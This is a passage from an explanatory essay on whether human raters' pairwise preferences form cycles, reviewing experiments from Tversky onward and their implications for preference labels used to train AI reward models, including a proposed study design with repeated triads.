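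The spacing of the gambles seems to matter more. Tversky showed three sets of gambles to 36 other Harvard undergraduates and applied the criterion from the preliminary session. On the original set, 13 of the 36 met it. When the steps in probability were twice as large, only six met it, presumably because the differences were harder to ignore. When the steps in the prize shrank from 25 cents to 10 cents, eight met it, since a larger prize was now less attractive.

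By the same logic, a threshold cycle among AI responses requires small differences in accuracy that add up to a noticeable one, and differences in helpfulness large enough to decide comparisons where accuracy is close. Three responses picked at random often won't differ in this way, so a study of random triads could find few cycles even if many raters used thresholds.

### Choosing between college applicants

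Tversky's second experiment is closer to rating AI responses, because it used three attributes and instructions about their importance. Thirty-six undergraduates chose between hypothetical college applicants with percentile ranks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky told them that ability would naturally matter most, that the other two attributes had some value, and that the scores might not be perfectly reliable. Applicants who scored higher on ability scored lower on both other attributes.

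In the preliminary session, the students judged all 45 pairs of ten applicants. Fifteen students qualified for the main session because they chose mostly by the other two attributes when applicants were close in ability and mostly by ability when they were far apart. Tversky estimated how large a difference in ability each of these students needed before ability decided the choice. He then gave each student five new profiles, spaced so that neighbours differed in ability by less than the student's threshold and applicants three or four steps apart differed by more. About two weeks after the preliminary session, these students judged each of the ten pairs of new profiles three times.

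The students chose the less able applicant 78% of the time when comparing neighbouring profiles, but chose the more able applicant in 43 of 45 judgments when comparing the two profiles furthest apart. Based on each student's majority choice for each pair, 30.7% of the triads were cyclic.

The students agreed almost unanimously on the most distant pair, so they were not guessing, even though that rate is close to the 25% expected from guessing. With five options, the rate also cannot exceed 50%, however cyclic a person's preferences are. It is more useful to compare the observed rate with what each theory predicts for these students after allowing for inconsistent answers. Tversky estimated 19.9% under weak stochastic transitivity and 30.2% under the lexicographic semiorder. The observed rate was significantly higher than 19.9% and very close to 30.2%.

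None of the students had noticed that their choices were intransitive, and a few emphatically denied it. After seeing the record, one said there must have been a mistake. But when Tversky explained the threshold rule, the same student called it a reasonable way to choose. So people can accept both transitivity and a rule that violates it, which suggests that asking labelers to be consistent would not be enough to prevent such cycles.

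Small steps can also add up over a longer series of choices than Baumann's diner makes. Tversky describes someone who plans to buy a car for $2,089 and adds one accessory after another, each at a seemingly negligible cost. The car ends up costing $2,593, and the buyer may now prefer the car without accessories. Similarly, if a developer revises a response repeatedly, and each revision makes it more helpful but slightly less accurate, a labeler might approve every change but prefer the original to the final version.

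### The additive difference model

A threshold is an extreme case of the additive difference rule, which also covers counting. Let $u_i(A)$ be how good response $A$ is on attribute $i$, and let the *difference function* $\phi_i$ convert a difference on that attribute into an advantage or disadvantage. The rater prefers $A$ to $B$ if these add up to more than zero:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_i\big(u_i(A)-u_i(B)\big)>0$$

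In Tversky's version, the *additive difference model*, each $\phi_i$ is continuous and increasing, and $\phi_i(-\delta)=-\phi_i(\delta)$, so an advantage for $A$ is an equally large disadvantage for $B$. A threshold corresponds to a $\phi_i$ that stays almost flat up to $\varepsilon$ and then rises steeply.

Comparing options attribute by attribute is often easier than working out each option's overall value. For example, it is easier to judge which of two applicants is more intelligent than to combine one applicant's intelligence and emotional stability into a single value. Comparing by attribute also makes it obvious when one option is slightly better on everything, and differences that roughly balance can cancel out. Tversky expected people to compare this way when they see the options' attributes next to each other, and to form overall values when they see the options one at a time. Labelers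 usually see two responses side by side, so they could plausibly compare by attribute, although they don't see the attributes laid out in rows.

Tversky proved when preferences of this kind are transitive for all possible options:

- With one attribute, they are always transitive.
- With two attributes, they are transitive if and only if $\phi_1(\delta)=\phi_2(t\delta)$ for some positive number $t$.
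- With three or more attributes, they are transitive if and only if every difference function is linear, so that $\phi_i(\delta)=t_i\delta$ for some positive $t_i$.

With two attributes, the functions can be curved without causing cycles as long as they have the same shape. Let $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ be the differences between two responses. Since $\phi_2$ is increasing, $\phi_2(t\delta_1)+\phi_2(\delta_2)$ is positive exactly when $t\delta_1+\delta_2$ is positive. The curvature therefore doesn't affect which response wins, and the rater chooses as if comparing weighted sums of the two attributes. The rater of the Rome itineraries doesn't meet this condition because only the function for accuracy has a flat stretch.

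With three attributes, curvature no longer cancels out. Suppose that all three have the same difference function $\phi$, and that three responses differ as follows, where $a$ and $b$ are positive:

| Difference | Accuracy | Completeness | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minus B | $a$ | $b$ | $-(a+b)$ |
| B minus C | $b$ | $-(a+b)$ | $a$ |
| C minus A | $-(a+b)$ | $a$ | $b$ |

Every row gives the same total, $\phi(a)+\phi(b)-\phi(a+b)$. If the total is positive, the rater prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and if it is negative, the cycle runs the other way. Avoiding a cycle for every $a$ and $b$ requires $\phi(a+b)=\phi(a)+\phi(b)$, and the only continuous functions with that property are linear. Using a differently shaped function for each attribute does not help, because responses can be equal on one attribute, and the condition for two attributes then forces the other two functions to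 have the same shape.

If $a=b=1$, this is the earlier attribute-counting example with completeness and clarity swapped. A rater who thinks a two-point difference is less than twice as important as a one-point difference gets the same cycle as from counting attributes, while a rater who thinks it is more than twice as important gets the reverse cycle. Both raters take every difference into account, so a cycle can occur even when a rater ignores no information.

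Tversky extends the additive difference model to choice probabilities by making the probability of choosing $A$ an increasing function of the total. If that function is logistic and there are at least three attributes, then by the theorem, transitivity makes every $\phi_i$ linear, and the result is the Bradley-Terry model with a weighted sum as the reward. So for raters of this kind, either the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right or there are cycles somewhere among the possible responses. These cycles may be rare, however. If the difference functions are nearly linear, only responses with nearly equal totals form cycles, and Tversky warns that these could be very hard to find without knowing the functions.

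### Thresholds or gradual weighing

Thresholds and gradual weighing can both produce cycles, so the gamble experiment alone does not show which one the students used. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) compared the two explanations on Tversky's data and four replications. The five studies had 116 participants, 90 of whom went through the full set of choices.

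Their simplified additive difference model uses only the number of steps $d$ between two gambles, from 1 for neighbours to 4 for a and e. The strength of preference for the larger prize is

$$s(d)=a_0+a_1d$$

and the logistic function turns it into the chance of choosing that gamble. The constant $a_0$ makes cycles possible. Without it, $s(d)$ would have the same sign at every distance, and the person would always favour either the larger prize or the better chance. Cycles occur if the line crosses zero between one and four steps. The rival threshold model has one constant strength of preference below the threshold and another above it.

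For the student who chose e over a 85% of the time, Ranyard and colleagues estimated $a_0=2.52$ and $a_1=-0.98$, so the preference reverses at about 2.6 steps. The two models imply the following chances of choosing the larger prize:

| Steps apart | Student's choices | Gradual model | Threshold model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 82% | 74% |
| 2 | 65% | 64% | 74% |
| 3 | 43% | 40% | 33% |
| 4 | 15% | 20% | 33% |

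The gradual model fits much better than the threshold model, even though it has two parameters rather than three. Across the five studies, a gradual model with cycles was the best fit for 23 participants and a threshold model with cycles for only two. Both fitted well for another nine, and the tests could not separate them. A Bayesian analysis similarly favored the gradual model for 31 participants and the threshold model for four, and was inconclusive for six.

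This is fairly strong evidence that, contrary to Tversky's suggestion, most people with cyclic choices over these gambles were not simply ignoring small differences in probability. It is weaker evidence about other tasks, because the gradual model relies on the even spacing of the gambles, and Ranyard and colleagues do not claim that it applies elsewhere.

If raters of AI responses also weigh differences gradually, deleting a threshold clause from their guidelines would not be enough to prevent cycles. Their penalties for inaccuracy would also have to add up, so that the penalty for two wrong opening times when comparing X with Z equals the penalty for the difference between X and Y plus the penalty for the difference between Y and Z. The weights they give to differences in helpfulness would have to add up in the same way.

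## Telling a real cycle from noise

Someone who flips a coin for each of the three pairs in a triad will produce a cycle 25% of the time, so a count of cycles can't be interpreted without a rate to compare it with. Across the ten main sets of lotteries in Butler and Pogrebna's experiment, 26.5% of the students' answers were cyclic. That is close to the coin-flip rate, but the students' repeated answers suggest that many of them were not guessing.

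One in four is also the wrong comparison for a rater who usually gets it right. Suppose a rater really ranks three responses A, B, C but gives the wrong verdict on each pair with probability $e$. A cycle appears if the only error is on A and C, or if the rater gets A and C right but errs on both other pairs:

$$P(\text{cycle})=(1-e)^2e+e^2(1-e)=e(1-e)$$

At an error rate of 50%, the choices are coin flips and form a cycle 25% of the time. At 10%, they form a cycle 9% of the time. The cycle A over B, B over C and C over A appears 8.1% of the time, and the reverse cycle only 0.9%. When many people share a ranking, errors alone can make nearly all their cycles run the same way. Birnbaum therefore does not accept a surplus of cycles in one direction as proof that preferences are cyclic, which weakens one of Tversky's arguments.

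Error rates can also differ between pairs. Butler and Pogrebna put the maximum rate of cycles from random errors around a fixed ranking at 25%. This limit holds if the rater is no more likely to err on A and C than on either of the other pairs. But A and C may be so different that the rater can only guess between them, while the other two comparisons are easy. That rater would produce a cycle half the time.

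Asking the same rater to judge the same pairs again shows the error rate, which three verdicts alone do not. If the rater's preference stays the same, the two verdicts on a pair differ only when exactly one is an error, which has probability $2e(1-e)$. For a rater with one ranking and the same error rate on every pair, this is twice the chance of a cycle, so the expected share of cycles is half the share of verdicts that change on repetition. In the repeated judgments from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people failed to repeat 41.4% of their "slightly better" verdicts. If all those changes were errors, about 21% of triads of similarly close responses would be cyclic even if no one had a cyclic preference.

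The number of cycles is also a poor measure of how far someone's choices are from a ranking. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine someone whose choices among 102 options fit a ranking except for one reversed pair. That reversal creates one cyclic triad if the two options are two places apart in the ranking, and 100 if they are the best and the worst. In a dataset with many responses per prompt, a single wrong label could likewise create many cycles.

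### Rankings that change between choices

Repeated choices also show how often a person prefers A to B, and Tversky used these frequencies to test weak stochastic transitivity. Regenwetter and colleagues argue that even a clear violation need not mean that the person ever had a cyclic preference. In their example, an advisor meets a student three times a week and always picks whichever of two places is nearer to where she has just been teaching. She teaches in a different building each day. Over the term, she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. But each day she ranks the places by distance, so her preferences on that day cannot form a cycle.

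A rater's priorities might shift in the same way. Suppose one rater holds each of the three rankings from the majority cycle over the seasons responses a third of the time, perhaps because the rater has just caught a wrong figure in one session and struggled through a dense explanation in another:

| Ranking at the time | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | yes | yes | no |
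| B, C, A | no | yes | yes |
| C, A, B | yes | no | yes |
| Share of the time | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

This is the Condorcet cycle again, with moments in place of people. If the rater switched rankings at random before every comparison, three verdicts would form a cycle a third of the time: 8/27 in the direction of the table and 1/27 in the other. So even a rate above that of coin flips is compatible with transitive preferences at every moment. (A language model that samples its verdicts might also be switching between rankings.)

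Regenwetter and colleagues therefore replace the old test with one that allows for such changes. Any ranking of three responses agrees with at least one and at most two of the preferences A over B, B over C and C over A. The average over any mixture of rankings must lie between the same limits:

$$1\le P(A\succ B)+P(B\succ C)+P(C\succ A)\le 2$$

Since $P(C\succ A)=1-P(A\succ C)$, the upper limit is equivalent to the *triangle inequality*:

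$$P(A\succ B)+P(B\succ C)-P(A\succ C)\le 1$$

The lower limit is the same inequality applied to the reverse cycle. The rater in the table passes with a sum of exactly 2. A second advisor in the example chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time. These choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, but their sum is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1. No mixture of rankings can produce them, because a mixture that puts A above B 90% of the time and B above C 90% of the time must put A above C at least 80% of the time.

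With up to five options, choice frequencies fit some mixture of rankings if and only if every group of three satisfies the triangle inequalities. Larger sets require further conditions.

### What the reanalysis found

Tversky reported significant violations of weak stochastic transitivity for five students. In 1985, Iverson and Falmagne showed that he had used the wrong statistical distribution, and that only one violation was significant with the right one. Regenwetter and colleagues found that the choice frequencies of six of Tversky's eight students violated the triangle inequalities, but only one violation was clearly significant and another was borderline, even though Tversky had selected these students because they seemed prone to cycles.

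The reanalysis covered more than 20 other studies of people and animals. Of 107 datasets that pooled choices across participants, 12 fell outside the limits, four of them significantly. Chance alone would be expected to produce about that many significant results at a 5% significance level. Pooled data are weak evidence about individuals, because people with opposite cycles cancel out. Some of these studies also let participants go back and change earlier answers. Among the studies with enough data on each individual, none of the five people in one study violated the limits significantly, but four of the 12 birds in another did.

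Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated Tversky's experiment with 18 unselected students. They used his gambles at 2007 prices, a set with equal expected values, and a set with prizes such as sandwiches and movie rentals. Each student chose between the gambles in each pair 20 times. Only two of the 54 sets of choices significantly violated the triangle inequalities, both from the same student. One of those two sets contained 29 cyclic triads out of 200. Another student had 55, but a mixture of rankings could easily explain that student's choice frequencies.

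In simulations, the test detected about 77% of violations when the true choice frequencies were random points outside the limits. A real person's frequencies might lie closer to the limits, where violations are harder to detect. Failing to reject a mixture of rankings also doesn't show that the person's choices came from one. Ranyard and colleagues note that a transitive model and a model with cycles both fit well for five of the six students in Tversky's data whose choices violated weak stochastic transitivity.

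Bayesian analyses, which measure how strongly the data favour one model over another, have found more evidence against transitivity. Ranyard and colleagues report that Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober found strong evidence against weak stochastic transitivity for six of Tversky's eight students, and against the triangle inequalities for three. Four later replications produced strong evidence against the triangle inequalities for about a quarter of participants. These analyses compared transitive models with a model that allowed any choice frequencies, so the results alone do not show that cyclic preferences were the cause.

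*Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) reports three experiments that also found violations of transitivity, using the method that Regenwetter and colleagues recommend. People were much more often transitive when the display made it easier to assess each option as a whole. This fits Tversky's expectation that comparing attribute by attribute encourages cycles. A study of response labels could therefore find more or fewer cycles depending on how its interface presents the responses.

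### Estimating errors from repeated pairs

In a mixture of rankings, every change of answer is a change of preference. Birnbaum thinks people also make mistakes, and that the triangle inequality can then mislead in both directions. Suppose someone always ranks three options in the order A, B, C, but errs 10% of the time when comparing A with B or B with C, and 30% of the time when comparing A with C. The frequencies of A over B, B over C and C over A are then 90%, 90% and 30%, which add up to 2.1. These are the same as the second advisor's frequencies, but they come from one fixed ranking.

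The test can also miss real cycles. One of Birnbaum's 22 students mostly gave transitive answers at first. The same student then gave the same cycle both times for all four sets of lotteries in the last eight of 30 sessions. The student's sums, averaged over all sessions, lay between 1.52 and 1.78, well within the limits. Of the seven students with significant evidence of cyclic preferences, three satisfied the triangle inequalities perfectly.

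Averages hide such a change because they don't show which answers occurred together. Birnbaum's *true and error model* uses the complete patterns. Each person judges all three pairs twice within a short session, which gives $8\times 8=64$ possible combinations of answers. The model assumes that the person has one true pattern of preferences throughout the session, which may be cyclic, and that each pair has its own error rate. Birnbaum uses the combinations to estimate how common each of the eight true patterns is and how often people err on each pair. To test transitivity, he sets the share of the two cyclic patterns to zero and measures how much worse the model fits.

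Repeating the three comparisons works because errors rarely produce the same cycle twice. A person with a fixed ranking who errs on each pair 10% of the time gives the more likely cycle in 8.1% of sets of three answers, but gives it in both of two sets only 0.7% of the time. A person with a real cyclic preference and the same error rate gives their own cycle in both sets 53% of the time.

The approaches also make different assumptions about how quickly preferences change. The statistical test that Regenwetter and colleagues use treats repeated choices as independent, as if the person drew a new ranking each time. Birnbaum found that students gave more similar answers in sessions that were closer together. This pattern appeared in 21 of the 22 students and was statistically significant in 15, which suggests that preferences drift over time rather than being redrawn at every choice. He reports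 similar departures from independence in the data of Regenwetter and colleagues, although other researchers have disputed that analysis.

Regenwetter and colleagues object to error models on the grounds that a theory is unsatisfying if people err almost half the time. Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, estimated an error rate of 41% for one pair of lotteries. It is hard to say whether someone who changes their answer that often is making mistakes or has no settled preference. The true and error model also failed to fit three of the 22 students in the later experiment, including the one who ended with a cycle. Even so, errors are very unlikely to have produced eight sessions as consistent as that student's.

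Studies that use error models have found few cycles of the kind that thresholds predict. *Risky decision making* (2016) reports that few people in newer studies of Tversky's gambles behaved as a lexicographic semiorder implies, and that other experiments contradicted predictions that all such rules make. Birnbaum describes the cycles in earlier studies with error models as significant but rare.

### Evidence for real cycles

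Butler and Pogrebna's lotteries are the main exception. A cycle was the most common of the eight possible answer patterns for three of the ten main triples and the second most common for another five. In the triple with prizes of £15, £10 and £27, 85 of the 100 students answered in a cycle at least once, and 34 did so both times. A control triple of a more conventional design produced cycles only 6% of the time.

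The repeated answers are better evidence than these totals. Across the ten triples, students had 1,000 chances to give the same three answers twice. They did so 366 times, compared with 125 expected from guessing, and 117 of the repeated patterns were cycles. If mistakes around a ranking had produced most of the cycles, cycles should have made up a smaller share of repeated patterns than of all patterns, but they made up 32% of repeated patterns and 26.5% of all patterns. The 51 students who changed their answers least also had more cycles than the rest, averaging 6.2 out of a possible 20 compared with 4.6.

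Butler and Pogrebna also asked students to rank all three lotteries in each triple. If all their answers came from a single mixture of transitive rankings, students would rank an option first no more often than they chose it in either pair. But for the triple just mentioned, they ranked the certain £10 first 48.5% of the time and chose it over the £27 lottery only 35.5% of the time. Butler and Pogrebna take this as evidence for cyclic preferences, but it could also mean that adding a third option changes how people see the other two. Someone's answers could then differ between the two tasks even if they were transitive within each.

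Birnbaum reanalysed the data, allowing for errors, and found convincing evidence of cycles in only three of the 11 triples. He estimated that 34% to 51% of students had the same cyclic preference in each of these. The 51% estimate is for the £27 triple, which his model fitted poorly. In that triple, 33 students gave the main cycle the first time but not the second, while only 13 did the reverse. Students had ranked the lotteries between the two rounds, which may have made their later choices more consistent. The model fitted the other two triples well, so this problem does not explain all the cycles.

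Response times offer another way to separate preferences from noise. People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference and make more mistakes when a choice is close. If cycles came mostly from mistakes, at least one choice in each cycle should tend to be slow. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, turned this idea into a formal test. Let $p_{xy}$ be how often someone chooses $x$ over $y$, and let $F_{xy}(t)$ be the proportion of those choices made within time $t$. The test concludes that the person prefers $x$ if, for every $t$,

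$$p_{xy}F_{xy}(t)\ge p_{yx}F_{yx}(t)$$

and the inequality is strict for some $t$. In words, among the decisions faster than any given deadline, $x$ never comes out behind.

To see why this is enough, let $s$ be the momentary strength of preference for $x$ over $y$. It varies from one choice to the next, and the person chooses $x$ whenever it is positive. If a stronger preference always means a faster choice, the decisions made before a deadline are those where $s$ is above some value $c$ or below $-c$. The condition then says that $s$ exceeds $c$ at least as often as it falls below $-c$, for every $c$. Its average therefore cannot be negative:

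$$\mathbb{E}[s]=\int_0^\infty \big[P(s>c)-P(s<-c)\big]\,dc\ge 0$$

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues define the person's underlying preference by the sign of this average, so they don't have to assume a particular shape for the noise. If each option has a utility, even one that changes from moment to moment, then $s$ is the difference between two utilities plus noise that averages zero. Around a triad, the three averages must sum to zero, as differences in reward do, so they cannot all be positive. Therefore, neither ordinary mistakes nor a mixture of such utilities can explain a cycle that passes the test on all three pairs.

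They applied the test to two existing experiments with gambles, one in which 60 people each made every choice 48 times and one in which 30 people each made every choice 20 times. The test often could not determine a preference. It could settle every pair in only 21% of the possible cycles in the larger experiment and 54% in the smaller one. Of these, an average of 19.2% and 13.8% per person, respectively, were real cycles. The test also confirmed 19% of the violations of weak stochastic transitivity in the larger experiment and 40% in the smaller one. The remaining violations may be noise or real cycles that the test could not confirm. In many of the confirmed cycles, people accepted a series of small trade-offs but rejected their combined effect, like the buyer who keeps adding accessories to a car.

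The conclusion that no transitive model can explain these cycles depends heavily on the link between response time and strength of preference. If the rater who switches between three rankings took equally long over every comparison, the response times for the two choices in each pair would have the same distribution, and the more frequent choice would always pass the test. The rater would then count as having a cyclic preference despite always having a ranking. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues would expect this rater to decide faster between the top and bottom of a ranking than between neighbours, which would make the test inconclusive. That expectation is plausible for simple gambles but less safe for page-long responses, where the time may depend mostly on how carefully someone reads.

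Taken together, the evidence makes it unlikely that noise explains every cycle, but the estimates depend on what each method counts as noise.

### A design for response labels

A study of response labels could avoid most of these ambiguities by having each rater judge complete triads twice. For each prompt, the rater would compare A with B, B with C and C with A, with comparisons for other prompts in between. Later in the same session, the rater would judge the three pairs again. The following table shows what different causes would produce if raters always chose one response:

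| Cause | Pooled majorities | Cycle in one set of three verdicts | Same cycle in both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | tied | 25% | 3% |
| One shared ranking with 10% errors | transitive | 9% | 0.7% |
| Three rankings, redrawn at each choice | cyclic | 33% | 9% |
| Three rankings, each kept for a session | cyclic | 0% | 0% |
| One shared cyclic preference with 10% errors | cyclic | 73% | 53% |

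The "three rankings" are those of the rater whose priorities shift, and all three are equally common. If a different group of raters held each ranking instead, the result would match the fourth row. The three causes that produce cyclic majorities look alike in pooled labels but differ sharply when the same rater judges the whole triad twice.

Repeating the comparisons also makes rare cycles easier to find. Suppose that 5% of triads are cyclic for a given rater, and that each verdict has a 10% chance of being an error. Among 1,000 triads, one set of verdicts would contain about 122 cycles, compared with 90 if all the preferences were transitive. But an error rate of about 14% would produce the same number without any cyclic preferences. With two sets of verdicts, about 33 triads would have the same cycle both times, compared with about seven from errors alone at the 10% rate. The share of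 verdicts that changed between the two sets would show whether that rate was right.

The responses should change sides between the two sets. If the interface shows A to the left of B, B to the left of C, and C to the left of A, a rater who always clicks the left response produces a perfect cycle. Swapping the sides reverses that cycle, so the habit no longer looks like a consistent preference. Birnbaum swapped positions for this reason. He also included choices in which one lottery was better in every respect, to catch people who answered at random. Five students chose the worse lottery more than half the time in these checks, but they did so consistently because they preferred a narrow range of prizes. Failing a check question is therefore not enough reason to discard a rater.

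Raters also need a way to declare a tie. Regenwetter and colleagues recommend this because a forced choice makes people invent preferences. A rater who finds all three responses equally good would otherwise have to guess, and some of the guesses would form cycles. Two ties and one strict preference should go in a separate category, since that pattern is neither a ranking nor a full cycle.

Finally, the dataset must record who gave each verdict and when. Rater identities let an analyst count cycles within each person before looking at majorities, and session times show whether a person's ranking changes from one day to the next. If a person switches between rankings, modeling their verdicts requires a different set of scores for each state of mind, but no set of scores fits a preference that is cyclic at a single moment.

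The main practical difficulty is that raters may remember their earlier verdicts. A student who sees two lotteries again may not recall the earlier choice, but a rater who has just read two long answers about the seasons probably will. Repeating a verdict from memory would make errors look rarer and could turn an accidental cycle into a repeated one. Longer gaps between repeats would help, but they also give preferences time to change. A sensible study would vary the gap and check whether the estimated share of cycles stays the same. Asking many raters to judge each triad twice seems more realistic than asking a few to judge it 60 times.

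Ordinary preference data with one label per pair cannot support any of this analysis. When different people labeled the three pairs, a cycle could have any of the causes in the table. Even thousands of labels for each pair would show only which response most raters prefer, not what individual raters prefer.

Transitive majorities don't show whether individual raters have cyclic preferences. Suppose two thirds of raters rank the responses A, B, C and one third rank them C, B, A. Then A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C, each in two thirds of the labels. The proportions would be the same if one third of raters ranked the responses A, B, C, another third preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, and the rest had the reverse cycle, even though two thirds of these raters would have cyclic preferences.

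## Cycles among human raters of documents and AI outputs

The closest existing study to the design just described used images, and there is very little comparable data on chatbot responses. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) asked ten professional designers to compare logos, posters, flyers and other graphics that four text-to-image models had made from the same prompts. Each designer compared all the images for a prompt, so the data could in principle reveal cycles within one person as well as majority cycles.

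### Ten designers and four image models

The designers worked in two groups of five. One group judged overall preference, mood and tone, visual hierarchy, colour harmony and typographic craft. The other judged overall preference and whether the colours, layout and text matched a literal description in the prompt. Each of these nine criteria had its own 80 prompts. Designers saw two images at a time, without the models' names, and had to choose the one they preferred. For each designer and prompt, Zhu and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the choices and used the resulting ranking of the four images in their analyses.

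The released data contain no cycles within any designer's choices. This is too clean to take at face value. Nine criteria, 80 prompts and five designers make 3,600 sets of four images, which contain 14,400 triads. If every designer had a consistent ranking but made an error on one comparison in a thousand, about 14 triads would be cyclic. An error rate of 10% would produce about 1,300. The designers also worked quickly, averaging less than two and a half minutes per prompt, and designers in a group split three to two on nearly half of the pairs.

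The procedure may have removed the cycles. Zhu and colleagues write that designers made all six comparisons for each prompt, but also that they kept choosing "until their ranking was settled". If the interface skipped pairs whose outcome followed from earlier choices, nobody could have produced a cycle. Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, proposes software that skips such pairs to save annotators' time, ideally after a sample of their work has shown they are consistent. Or the designers may have repeated comparisons until their choices fitted a ranking. Either way, the absence of cycles is little evidence that each designer's preferences were transitive.

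### Majority cycles among the designers

Zhu and colleagues next took the majority preference of the five designers on each pair and counted the prompts where any three of the four images formed a cycle. For comparison, they repeatedly drew five people and four items from three older datasets:

| What people compared | Share with a majority cycle |
|---|---|
| Designs: overall preference (same rate in both groups) | 15.0% |
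| Designs: accuracy of layout | 15.0% |
| Designs: colour harmony | 13.8% |
| Designs: mood and tone | 12.5% |
| Designs: accuracy of colours | 11.3% |
| Designs: visual hierarchy | 8.7% |
| Designs: typographic craft | 7.5% |
| Designs: accuracy of text | 6.2% |
| Films | 14.6% |
| Sushi | 10.7% |
| Photo-style images | 6.0% |
| Five random rankings | 21.1% |

The random rate of 21.1% is much higher than the 6.9% for five random rankings of three responses because four items contain four triads, while three items contain only one. Across all nine criteria, 84 of the 720 prompts (11.7%) had a majority cycle, compared with about 152 expected from random rankings. The rate was below 21.1% for every criterion, and significantly below it for four. On the other 88% of prompts, the majority preferences gave a consistent ranking of the four images. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning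 LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that some reward model can match the direction of every majority preference whenever those preferences are transitive.

The sushi data come from about 5,000 people who ranked ten kinds of sushi, and the film data from users' ratings of 100 popular films. For the photo-style images, ten annotators had ranked the output of nine image models, and Zhu and colleagues kept the best four models. Individual cycles are impossible in all three datasets because each person's preferences were recorded as rankings or ratings. People agreed most about the photo-style images, which also had the fewest cycles. But they agreed more about films than about sushi, and films still had more cycles, so the level of agreement does not determine how often cycles occur.

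If cycles come from trade-offs between attributes, they should be more common when raters judge overall preference than when they judge a narrow criterion such as typography. When designers judged overall preference, 15% of prompts had a cycle, compared with 10.7% when they judged a single quality. This difference is in the expected direction, but with only 160 prompts for overall preference, it could easily be due to chance.

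At least two of the three majorities in each of these cycles were 3–2, the narrowest possible with five designers. Each designer's ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so five rankings supply at most ten votes. Every majority needs at least three votes, and a cycle with only one 3–2 majority would need at least 11 in total. A single designer could have broken any of the cycles by reversing one choice. The table therefore shows how often panels of five produce a cycle, and a larger panel might rank many of the same images consistently.

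### Whether a low rate excludes factions

Zhu and colleagues argue that factions with incompatible tastes would push the rate of cycles above the random rate of 21.1%, whereas a weak shared ranking with individual noise would push it below. Since no criterion exceeded the random rate, they rule out factions and recommend training one model on everyone's preferences instead of a mixture of models for different tastes.

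But factions do not generally raise the rate. Suppose three designers share one ranking and the other two share the opposite one. The larger faction wins every vote, so there are no majority cycles. With three factions of two, two and one, any two factions can outvote the third, so the panel behaves like three raters. If the factions' rankings are random, a given triad is cyclic 5.6% of the time, less than the 6.9% for five independent designers. The rate would exceed the random level only if at least three factions had rankings that tended to conflict in the pattern of the seasons example, prompt after prompt.

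The study's measure of agreement between designers is more informative. It is the average Kendall correlation between pairs of designers, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Averages for the nine criteria ranged from 0.10 to 0.22. Opposed factions of three and two would give −0.2, so the data rule out that split as a general explanation. But an average in the observed range could still come from four designers who agree perfectly and one who always reverses them, which would give +0.2, or from two factions with unrelated tastes and some noise.

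One direct test for factions is whether the same designers side with each other across prompts. Zhu and colleagues compared each designer with the others. In one group, the same person was in the pair that disagreed most on each of the five criteria. In the other group, one person was in that pair on three of the four criteria. They interpret this as one unusual designer per group, which seems reasonable. But with only five people in a group, it is hard to tell whether that designer has an unusual taste or is the only one in the group with a common taste. Training one model may still be sensible for such a small dataset, but the low rate of cycles is not a good reason to do so.

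They also trained models to predict the designers' preferences. A model that scored each image separately was right on 58.3% of validation pairs, while one that took both images as input was right on 61.1%. Almost all of the gain came from pairs on which the designers split 3–2, and majority cycles consist mostly of such pairs. This doesn't show that the second model learned any cycles, because comparing the images directly could help in other ways.

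### Judging the relevance of documents

Researchers who evaluate search engines studied transitivity well before anyone trained chatbots on preferences. If relevance judgments are transitive, people don't need to compare every pair of documents. In *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, first published in 2017, Hui and Berberich (2021) had crowd workers compare all 66 pairs of 12 documents for each of 12 search queries, with at least three workers judging each pair. One version of the task required workers to choose the more relevant document, and another also let them call the documents equivalent.

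With forced choices, 96% of the triples of documents were transitive, after combining the workers' verdicts on each pair. When ties were an option, only 75% were. Hui and Berberich conclude that only strict preferences are transitive. Adding up their results for the second version over all 12 queries shows where the violations came from:

| Verdicts on the three pairs | Triples | Intransitive |
|---|---|---|
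| No tie | 566 | 11 |
| One tie | 1,296 | 127 |
| Two ties | 530 | 530 |
| Three ties | 248 | 0 |

About four fifths of the violations consist of two ties and one preference, the pattern that a threshold for ties would produce. Forced choices looked more transitive by the usual definition, but they produced full cycles in 97 of the 2,640 triples, compared with 11 when workers could declare a tie.

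Amidei suggests that chance could explain the difference between the two versions. If workers picked at random, 75% of triples would be transitive with two options per pair, but 13 in 27, or 48%, with three. Correcting for chance reduces the difference but doesn't eliminate it. On a scale where 0 is the chance level and 1 is perfect transitivity, the forced choices score about 0.85 and the choices with ties about 0.51.

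These are aggregated verdicts, and most workers judged too few pairs to reveal individual cycles. For cycles within one rater, Hui and Berberich cite a 2008 experiment in which Carterette and colleagues had six trained judges make forced choices between documents. Each judge compared all three pairs in a triple, and 99% of the triples were transitive. The judges agreed with one another on only 74.5% of pairs, so they disagreed with each other far more often than they contradicted themselves. Mistakes on about 1% of pairs would be enough to explain the remaining cycles.

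Cycles may not be as rare when people judge AI responses. Document relevance is a single criterion, and a judge can give each document a rough grade before comparing any of them. Amidei warns that transitivity can fail when the criterion is as general as overall quality, which is what developers usually ask labelers about.

### The lack of triads in chatbot data

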